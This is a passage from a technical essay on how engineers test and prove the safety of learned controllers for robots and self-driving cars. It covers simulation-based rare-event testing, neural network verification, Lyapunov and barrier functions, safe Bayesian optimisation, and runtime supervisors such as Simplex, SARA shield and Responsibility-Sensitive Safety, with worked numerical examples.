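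Learning in operation makes the problem much worse. At four minutes per task, a session of 60 robot-hours with AgiBot's fleet allows about 900 attempts, which is well short of 3,000, and these are spread across many versions of the controller. A machine that keeps changing may never complete enough attempts with any one version to show that it is reliable. Statistical evidence could then support only the reliability of the learning process as a whole, and only if its future changes resemble its past ones.

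### Testing rare events in simulation

Most miles contain nothing difficult, so engineers can save a great deal of driving by testing only the dangerous moments. They split the crash rate into two parts:

crash rate = how often a situation occurs × how often the controller crashes in it

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the controller crashes in one of 1,000 such cases, or once per 100 million miles. Estimating the crash rate to within about 20 per cent takes 100 crashes, which would require about 10 billion miles on the road. A simulator that starts just before each cut-in would need only 100,000 short runs to produce as many.

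A related method, importance sampling, leaves the simulated traffic running but makes dangerous behaviour more common. If the car ahead brakes suddenly 1,000 times as often as in reality, each resulting crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous moments and corrected for their frequency. They also tested a real car on a track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Liu, the critic of Waymo's data, co-wrote the paper.

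The savings depend on knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as engineers believe, their estimate of the resulting crash rate will be five times too low, however many simulations they run. The estimate also leaves out any situation missing from the simulator. Cruise's engineers could have simulated thousands of collisions with pedestrians without finding the fault in San Francisco, unless the simulated laser scanners could also stop detecting a body beside the bumper.

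One way to check a simulator is to compare its traffic with real traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared crash rates, crash types, near misses, speeds and distances between cars. Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than crashes. But a simulator that reproduces near misses accurately can still be wrong about what happens after a collision, when sensors may be blocked or damaged.

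Engineers can also reconstruct real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with automated driving software. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with software that obeys the speed limit removes much of the cause.

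The later road data roughly match this pattern. Waymo reports two single-vehicle injury crashes against a benchmark of 72, a reduction of 97 per cent. For rear-end crashes, it reports 88 against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. This is moderately good evidence that the simulations correctly predicted which crashes the software prevents. It does not validate their predictions about deaths, because there have been too few fatal crashes on the road to compare.

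### Why fleet averages cannot isolate self-correction

A low crash rate does not show whether a car's self-correction is safe. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways that could explain a low rate, such as having sensors on every side, keeping to the speed limit and never being impaired by alcohol. If a car recovers from an error, there is usually no crash report. If the recovery causes a crash, the public report gives the type of crash and the car's speed but has no standard field for whether a recovery action was under way.

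If a recovery manoeuvre seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles, it would cause about three serious crashes over 271 million miles, as many as Waymo's entire fleet had. Recovery manoeuvres could therefore have caused all of those crashes or none of them, and the fleet's average would still be 95 per cent below the human benchmark. To show which is true, a company would have to publish how often its cars attempt each kind of recovery and what happens afterwards, and compare the results with those of stopping in similar situations. Even these data would cover only controllers that stay fixed between releases, as Waymo's apparently do, and not those that learn in operation.

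## Mathematical proofs about learned controllers

A mathematical proof about a learned controller covers every case in a stated set, including cases that have never occurred. It therefore does not depend on recorded crashes, as crash statistics do. A machine that keeps changing may never have enough crashes for useful statistics.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the usual safety claim as a formula. In simplified form, for every starting state in a set I and every disturbance in a set E,

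xₜ is not in A, for every step t from 0 to T

where xₜ is the machine's state after t steps and A is the set of forbidden states. For a braking car, I could contain all distances from 40 to 60 metres and all speeds up to 15 metres per second. E could contain all slopes and gusts up to a certain strength, and A every state in which the car touches the obstacle. A single exception makes the claim false. The claim doesn't cover a car that starts at 16 metres per second, a stronger gust, or anything after step T.

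### Bounding what a network can output

Suppose a network with two neurons decides how hard a car brakes. Its input x is how far the car's speed is above the target, in metres per second, and its output y is the braking in metres per second squared:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Engineers want to prove that the braking never exceeds 2.5 while x is between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Since 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Since 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3.

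These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. Braking of 3 would require h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately.

Cutting the range at −0.5 and 0.5 solves the problem. Within each piece, each neuron is either always on or always off, so the network reduces to a simple formula. The output is 0 in the first piece, 2x + 1 in the second, and (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) = 2 in the third. The braking therefore stays between 0 and 2, and the claim is true.

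Modern tools automate both steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, works. The tool bounds each neuron with two straight lines instead of two numbers, so that terms with the same input can cancel, as they did in the third piece. If the result is still inconclusive, it cuts the range into smaller pieces and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

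The computation a proof needs depends mainly on how many pieces the network has, with one piece for each possible combination of neurons being on or off. A network with n of these neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many neurons stay on or stay off over the whole range of inputs being checked, so a verification tool usually has to consider both states for far fewer than n neurons.

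*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the sizes of network that researchers now try to verify. One standard test uses 45 networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the questions about it involve changes to the image that range from altering one pixel to slightly altering all of them. Most recent VLA models are roughly 20 to 50 times larger than this classifier. They also use transformers, the type of network behind language models, whose outputs are harder to bound. The two image transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

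The tools can also fail to reach an answer on networks much smaller than a VLA model. One set of 60,000 questions was about six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. The leading tool ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each question and left 2,994 undecided.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the tool in fourth place had 94. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check. Rounding creates another gap, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a robot's computer rounds them. This can matter in practice. With Humanoid's robots, the same parameters gave slightly different results on two types of chip.

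### Computing reachable sets for the network and the machine

Whether a car stops in time depends on many braking commands in a row, so a bound on one command does not show whether it will. Engineers therefore compute the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could be in after a given time.

Suppose a car is 40 to 41 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 to 10.5 metres per second. A verification tool calculates that the network brakes at between 2 and 3 metres per second squared for every state in this range, which is called a box. A tenth of a second later, the distance is between 38.95 and 40 metres and the speed between 9.7 and 10.3 metres per second. The tool bounds the network's braking over this new box and repeats the calculation. If no box touches the obstacle, the proof covers every car that started in the first box.

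If a box touches the forbidden states, the car may still be safe. The range of speeds has already widened from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second, partly because the calculation combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, even though the network may brake harder at high speed. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often made large errors of this sort. Newer ones track how the variables depend on each other over several steps, or work backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that could lead to them.

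Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. The safety claim was true in eight, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. CLIPPER took half a second to check 50 steps of an adaptive cruise controller with six state variables, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. No tool solved the problem of a drone with 12 variables.

Each added variable greatly increases the computation required, because cutting every variable's range into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for 12. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names this "curse of dimensionality" as the weakness of reachable sets. A two-armed robot with seven joints per arm has 28 variables for the joints' positions and speeds alone, and the objects it handles add more.

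Cameras add thousands of inputs to a controller. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed an emergency braking system that estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from images of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network replaced the camera and generated the possible images for each distance. The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, then proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided.

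Most of those crashes were unavoidable. Full braking in this model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could stop in time in roughly 32 per cent of the grid.

The proof took 1,043 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor. With colour images, the researchers had proved 4,677 cells safe after 550 hours, and 1,825 were still undecided. Safety was harder to prove with a more accurate network for estimating distance. Its average error was 0.17 metres instead of 0.38, but ten hours of computation proved only 10 cells safe, compared with 120 for the less accurate network. Engineers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a worse controller.

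### Lyapunov functions

A reachable-set proof usually ends at step T. A Lyapunov function can show that a machine returns to its target and stays there indefinitely. It assigns each state a number V, which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Li and colleagues give the conditions:

- V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else in the region.
- From every state in the region except the target, V is lower at the next step.

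For a steering controller that removes a fraction g of its error e at each step, V = e² can serve as a Lyapunov function. After one step, V becomes (1 − g)²e², which is smaller than e² for any nonzero error exactly when g is between 0 and 2.

With a delay of one step, e² no longer works. If g is 0.5, an error of 10 centimetres stays at 10 for one step because the controller has not yet responded to it. But if p is the previous error, the function

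V = 24e² − 16ep + 11p²

does work. It is positive unless both errors are zero, and each step lowers it by exactly 5e² + 5p². In this example V falls from 2,400 to 1,900 during the first step, although the error itself has not changed.

A machine that starts where V is below some limit can't reach a state where V is above it. If all the states below that limit lie within the proven region and none are forbidden, the machine stays safe. Barrier functions, which supervisors can use during operation, rest on a similar idea.

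There is no general method for finding V for a complicated machine, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so a tool must then prove that they hold everywhere in between. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the region into pieces on which V is linear, so checking the corners of a piece is enough to show that V is positive throughout it. In one example, a network with eight neurons produced 16 pieces, ten of which violated a condition. The method adds the violations to the training data, then trains and checks again until none remain.

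Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such a network is co-NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no method can check every such network in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even so, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with an older general-purpose solver.

With constant disturbances, the machine may never settle exactly on its target. If g is 0.5 and wind pushes the car by up to 1 centimetre per step, the new error is at most half the old one plus 1 centimetre, so the car ends up within about 2 centimetres of the centre. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves results of this form for neural controllers and tests the method on six simulated machines, including a SCARA arm, a common design in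 factories. The machines in such studies still have few state variables. In the 2026 competition, nine control tasks that required safety over the entire permitted range had between two and six.

### Learning inside a safe region

These proofs concern a finished controller. A machine that learns by trying new settings also needs some assurance before each trial that the setting is safe. Safe Bayesian optimisation provides this by starting from a setting known to be safe and expanding the search outwards from there.

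Suppose engineers want to tune a robot arm that must stay at least 10 millimetres from an obstacle. SafeOpt, the best-known method, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the trials so far. For each untried setting, the model predicts the clearance and how uncertain that prediction is. SafeOpt allows a setting only if

predicted clearance − β × uncertainty ≥ 10 mm

where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 3, a setting with a prediction of 25 millimetres and an uncertainty of 4 passes, because its pessimistic estimate is 13. A setting with a prediction of 30 and an uncertainty of 8 fails, because its pessimistic estimate is 6. Each trial reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the safe region can grow. The method has to divide its trials between extending that region and finding the best setting inside it.

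*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) compares SafeOpt with a newer method, CoLSafe, on a real Franka arm that had to follow a path without hitting an obstacle. Both methods tuned the arm's stiffness in each of three directions, between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's reference value. The manufacturer's controller was the safe starting point. After every five experiments, the researchers ran another using each method's current estimate of the best settings. CoLSafe improved the arm's performance faster than SafeOpt did.

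Three parameters are very few compared with the 300 million that changed on AgiBot's robots. With ten possible values each, three parameters have 1,000 combinations and ten parameters have ten billion. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) warns that with more than ten parameters, these methods may have difficulty expanding the safe region at all. They are much better suited to tuning a hand-written inner loop than to retraining a network.

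The guarantee also depends on how quickly the clearance can change between settings. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes reported safety violations caused by incorrect model settings. A successor, LoSBO, instead requires a known upper limit on the rate of change. If the clearance is 30 millimetres at a stiffness of 1 and changes by at most 100 millimetres per unit of stiffness, every stiffness from 0.8 to 1.2 is safe. If the true limit is 200 millimetres per unit, the arm could hit the obstacle at a stiffness of 0.8.

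Measurement noise is another weak point. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, note that most algorithms assume noise of the same strength everywhere, with very few extreme values. Many real sensors violate these assumptions. Their method uses samples to estimate a bound on the noise, and they tested it on a simulated Franka arm.

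Even when the assumptions hold, these methods usually guarantee safety only with high probability. If each arm has a 95 per cent chance of completing its tuning without a violation, a factory that tunes 100 arms could expect violations on about five of them. That may be acceptable if a violation scratches a part, but not if it injures someone.

### Proofs after an update

Suppose training changes the two-neuron network to y = h₁ − w·h₂, where w was 1 in the original proof. At x = 1, the braking is 3 − w. If w falls to 0.4, the braking rises to 2.6, so the claim is false. The original proof is still correct, but it applies to the old network, which the car no longer uses.

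Engineers can instead prove the claim for a range of parameters. In this example, the braking stays between 0 and 2.5 for every w from 0.5 to 3. Learning can then change w within that range, and if an update would set it to 0.3, the software stops it at 0.5. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method that searches for the largest such region around a network's current parameters.

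*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning and tested it on a small grid game in which an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agent learned one layout and then trained on a second. After ordinary training on the second, it chose a safe move in 88 per cent of the dangerous positions in the first layout, and only 10 per cent of its runs there were safe. With its parameters confined to the proven region, both figures were 100 per cent, and it still mastered the second layout.

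The guarantee covers only the old layout. If the same method let a car adapt to worn tyres, the proof would show only that the car was still safe on new tyres. The method also needs a finite list of situations with every dangerous action marked, which is easy to make for a grid of 16 squares but doesn't exist for a road.

Without a proven range, engineers need a new proof after every update. AgiBot's fleet received new parameters every 50 training steps, while the proof for the emergency braking system took more than 1,000 hours of computation. Even if 100 processors split the work perfectly, a proof that long would take over ten hours for each new version.

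Reusing parts of the old proof could make a new controller faster to verify. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes two earlier tools that do this. IVAN first tries the cuts that worked on the old network, and FANC transfers old bounds to approximate versions of a network, such as one with rounded parameters. The Hyperlyve loop suggests that engineers could also keep the old Lyapunov function, test it on the new controller, and retrain it with any states where it fails.

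Reusing parts of earlier proofs can save only a modest amount of time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied tools that store a proven region partway through a network. If a new question leads to values inside that region, the tool can skip the remaining layers. A match after two of seven layers saves five-sevenths of the work, but creating and searching the stored regions also takes time, and reuse sometimes made verification slower. The team's own tool decides when reuse is worthwhile and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach. The study mainly concerns many questions about one network, and retraining a controller is likely to leave less of an old proof usable.

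### What counts as a pedestrian in pixels

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover only equations, which can leave out the physical faults that cause accidents. The X-15's designers could have proved a great deal about its controller without including an arcing motor in a wingtip. The proofs also need an exact definition of each forbidden state. "The car touches the obstacle" can easily be defined by a distance, but nobody can define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) acknowledges that for learned components "we do not have specifications".

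Many proofs about images start from one labelled picture and cover only small changes to it. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian putting on a raincoat changes the image far more. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers more meaningful changes, such as objects moving in the scene, but someone still has to list the changes that matter.

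A stronger approach is to analyse the vision system and the controller separately. Engineers assume that the vision system's distance estimate is never wrong by more than a set limit, for example 2 metres, and then prove that the controller stops in time for every error within that limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* calls such an assumption a perception contract. The proof gives the vision team an exact accuracy requirement, but engineers can only use recorded data to check whether the vision system meets it.

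*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses recorded runs to estimate statistical limits on perception errors. It divides the possible states into regions and estimates a separate limit for each, since a camera may be accurate at 10 metres and poor at 50. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent with 20 regions, each limit has to hold with 99.75 per cent confidence, which takes about 400 recorded runs per region. The recordings also have to resemble later conditions. In San Francisco, the Cruise car detected a woman as being beside it when she was in front of it and partly underneath, and recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to include an error like that.

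The emergency braking study generates the images instead of bounding the error. Its newer image generator has settings for physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a known range of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces. They also trained it on simulated images. Their result is useful for finding dangerous combinations of speed and distance, but it is weak evidence that a real car would stop.

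Proofs about smaller components have fewer of these problems. In Nashville, ordinary software kept the speed request between 20 and 73 miles per hour. An engineer can prove from a few lines of code that the request never exceeds 73, whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, and it remains valid after retraining as long as nobody changes those lines. It covers much less than people would like, because a car can still kill someone at 30 miles per hour. But for large networks and open roads, engineers can currently prove only modest claims like this about the machine in use.

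## Supervisors that overrule a learned controller during operation

A runtime supervisor is a separate component that checks each of the learned controller's commands before the machine carries it out, and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Its limits depend on the situation, unlike a fixed speed cap. Engineers then need a proof about the supervisor rather than the network.

### The Simplex design

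Many supervisors follow a design called Simplex. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two operates the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The safe controller is deliberately less capable so that engineers can analyse and predict its behaviour, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). On a robot arm, it might only brake.

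The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. If the safe controller takes over 8 centimetres from the obstacle, the robot hits it at about 0.45 metres per second, even though the safe controller works as designed. The proof covers only handovers that leave enough room to brake.

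A monitor therefore has to look at least one step ahead. If it checks the robot 20 times a second, the robot travels 5 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at any check with less than 15 centimetres left. It has to switch even earlier if the learned controller might accelerate the robot between checks. Switching much too early is safe but makes the learned controller useless. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calls the design of this switching rule the key challenge.

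Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that extensively verifies the fallback and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and checks the fallback during operation instead of proving it safe first. This helps when the only good fallback is too complicated to verify in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

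### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either leaves the learned controller alone or takes over completely. A barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the braking robot, it can be

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. If the robot is 0.3 metres away, h is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 metres, which is the room that would remain after an emergency stop.

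A filter then limits how quickly the robot may use up this room:

dh/dt ≥ −2h

The engineer chooses the factor 2. If the robot brakes at b metres per second squared, the distance shrinks at v and the stopping distance shrinks at vb/a, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/a = −1 + b/5

The limit is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so b has to be at least 3. If the learned controller already brakes at 4, the filter changes nothing. If the controller brakes at 1 or accelerates, the filter makes the robot brake at 3 instead.

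If the robot is at the same speed but 0.6 metres away, the filter requires no braking. At 0.1 metres, h is zero and the filter requires the full 5. As long as h has not become negative, the filter never requires more than the brakes can deliver. With a larger factor, the robot gets closer before it brakes, and then brakes harder.

The filter is simpler for robots that accept velocity commands directly. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), it picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the network proposed. Suppose the robot has 0.2 metres of clearance, and the network outputs 1 metre per second towards the obstacle and 0.5 sideways. With a factor of 2, the robot may approach at no more than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot slides past. Yang and colleagues also prove that h can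 dip slightly below zero because a computer works in steps, and that the dip shrinks as the steps get shorter.

The robot's 0.3 metres are enough only if the obstacle stays still, the sensor is exact and the brakes respond at once. Suppose instead that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres, and the obstacle is a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the speed in the safety standard ISO 13855. The robot then needs much more room:

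| Reason | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Braking from 1 metre per second | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement during the delay | 0.10 m |
| Sensor error | 0.03 m |
| Person's movement during the 0.3 seconds until the robot stops | 0.48 m |
| Total | 0.71 m |

At 0.3 metres, h is now −0.41 instead of 0.2, so the robot is already moving too fast. By the same calculation, its safe speed there is only about 0.25 metres per second. The person's movement accounts for two-thirds of the margin, so a supervisor that can tell people from fixed objects could let a robot move much faster near a wall than near a worker.

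### Separation and force limits near people

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, allows two ways of protecting people who share a robot's space. Speed-and-separation monitoring stops the robot before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person if it is moving too slowly to hurt them.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a supervisor called SARA shield. In each control cycle, the supervisor takes the next step of the robot's intended motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates all the space that each part of the robot and each part of a person's body could occupy until the robot is at rest. If these spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot takes the step only if the energy of a possible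 impact is below a limit for that part of the body. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. This guarantee carries forward indefinitely because the robot starts in a safe state and, at every later step, still has a verified way to reach one, as *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

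The energy limit depends on whether the robot could clamp the person against a table or another part of the robot. A sharp edge is allowed to hit a free hand with up to 0.375 joules, but a clamped hand with only 0.02. Neuromeka's arm, at up to 0.295 joules, would exceed all the limits for clamping by sharp tools.

To measure how much this protection limits a robot's progress, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated the robot moving through the same space under various rules, and compared how much of its path it completed with how much it would have completed without the protection.

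| Rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

A factory is unlikely to buy a robot that completes 7 per cent of its work, so better supervision could determine whether factories use robots near people at all. The fixed speed cap was slow and still not provably safe for sharp tools. On a real robot, SARA shield achieved 93.7 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for stopping at the last moment.

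The researchers also pressed tools of four shapes against a measuring device that imitated five parts of the body. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit. Because the researchers had told the system where the body part was, the measurements tested the robot's braking but not its ability to find a person. In the shared-workspace tests, a laboratory motion-tracking system located people. A factory would probably use scanners or cameras, and the proof would then need a reliable limit on their errors. The proof also assumes that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, but a hand snatching at a falling part may well be faster.

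The robot in these tests followed a scripted path, although the method comes from research on arms that learn. The shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) replaces a learning arm's unsafe actions and stops the arm before it can touch a person. The safety check is the same for scripted and learned motions, but the efficiency figures may differ, because a learned controller that often moves the arm towards people would trigger more braking.

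### Cars that always keep a way out

Matthias Althoff, who worked on SARA shield and the earlier research on learning arms, has applied the same reasoning to cars. Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a supervisor that works with any path planner, including a learned one. The planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do. The supervisor calculates everywhere they could legally go, finds the last moment on the path at which the car could still avoid all those places, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from that point. The manoeuvre must end in a state that stays safe, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may follow the path only if the supervisor finds such a manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has.

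Pek and Althoff tested this in 127 drives with a BMW. In one experiment, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy of a vehicle. The emergency manoeuvre stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW remained safe in all the experiments. The experiment with the random planner is especially good evidence for supervising learned controllers, because the supervisor evidently did not need sensible proposals. But the scenes were simple, and the car drove no faster than 15 metres per second.

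For denser traffic, the researchers recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich and calculated afterwards when the supervisor would have intervened. They reported results for the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks failed. They judged 47 of these failures justified. In 26, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly stepped into the road.

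The other 54 were unjustified. In 33 cases the supervisor lacked the right-of-way rules, and in 14 the software failed to find a manoeuvre that existed. The remaining seven occurred when a car ahead left the mapped area to park, so the supervisor treated any movement by that car as possible. The supervisor ran more than four checks a second during the drive of roughly 23 minutes, so several failed checks could belong to one intervention. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would not notice immediately, though a driver close behind might.

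Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car will not cause an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Later studies apply the method to harder cases. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to supervise a large language model that makes driving decisions, checking the model's suggestions until it finds a safe one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) considers road users the car cannot see, and lets the car act on an optimistic plan only if it also has a fallback that is safe wherever they might go. The calculation has to include every possible movement, but in practice it assumes that people follow traffic rules, which a child running into the road after a ball may not do.

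### Mobileye's safe distances

Calculating where everyone could go takes a lot of computation. In 2017, Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed simpler rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They make common-sense principles exact, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. For a car following another, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum safe distance as

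D = vρ + pρ²/2 + (v + pρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to p during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, p = 2, b = 4 and B = 8. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 rather than 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. If b stays at 4 but the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping dead, the distance rises to 65 metres.

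When the gap falls below D, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it is already stopped, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. In the example, if the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner and the two could collide. A very high B covers nearly every case but requires gaps so large that traffic can't flow normally. The company therefore wants regulators to help choose the values, because these values determine how much risk and delay other people have to accept.

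The car applies the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation simple. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one, because a car with others on every side may have no way to escape. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way of turning safety into conditions that a computer can check than as a way of driving. A learned planner can therefore choose the path while RSS limits what it may do.

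Pek and Althoff correctly object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because real drivers may not follow common sense. Their own guarantee also depends on other drivers behaving legally, although their prediction can adjust when a particular driver misbehaves. A more practical advantage of their method is that the car always has a complete emergency manoeuvre ready, and can swerve if braking would come too late.

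### Training with a filter and then removing it

A supervisor needs accurate measurements and computing time, and both can be scarce on a walking robot. Yang and colleagues therefore used their barrier filter only during training in simulation. The filter replaced unsafe commands, and the robot lost reward whenever it proposed one. They hoped the robot would learn to stay safe without the filter.

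They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the robot trained with the filter alone did worse than a robot that had never had one. It had probably learned to head straight for the goal, because the filter always steered it around obstacles and nothing penalised its own proposals. Combining the filter with a penalty largely solved this problem, though removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

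The penalty seems to account for most of the safety that remained without the filter. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is small enough to be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the difference grew, with 91.7 per cent against 87.6, so the filter probably helps in less predictable conditions. It also prevented collisions during training, which matters far more on a real machine than in a simulator.

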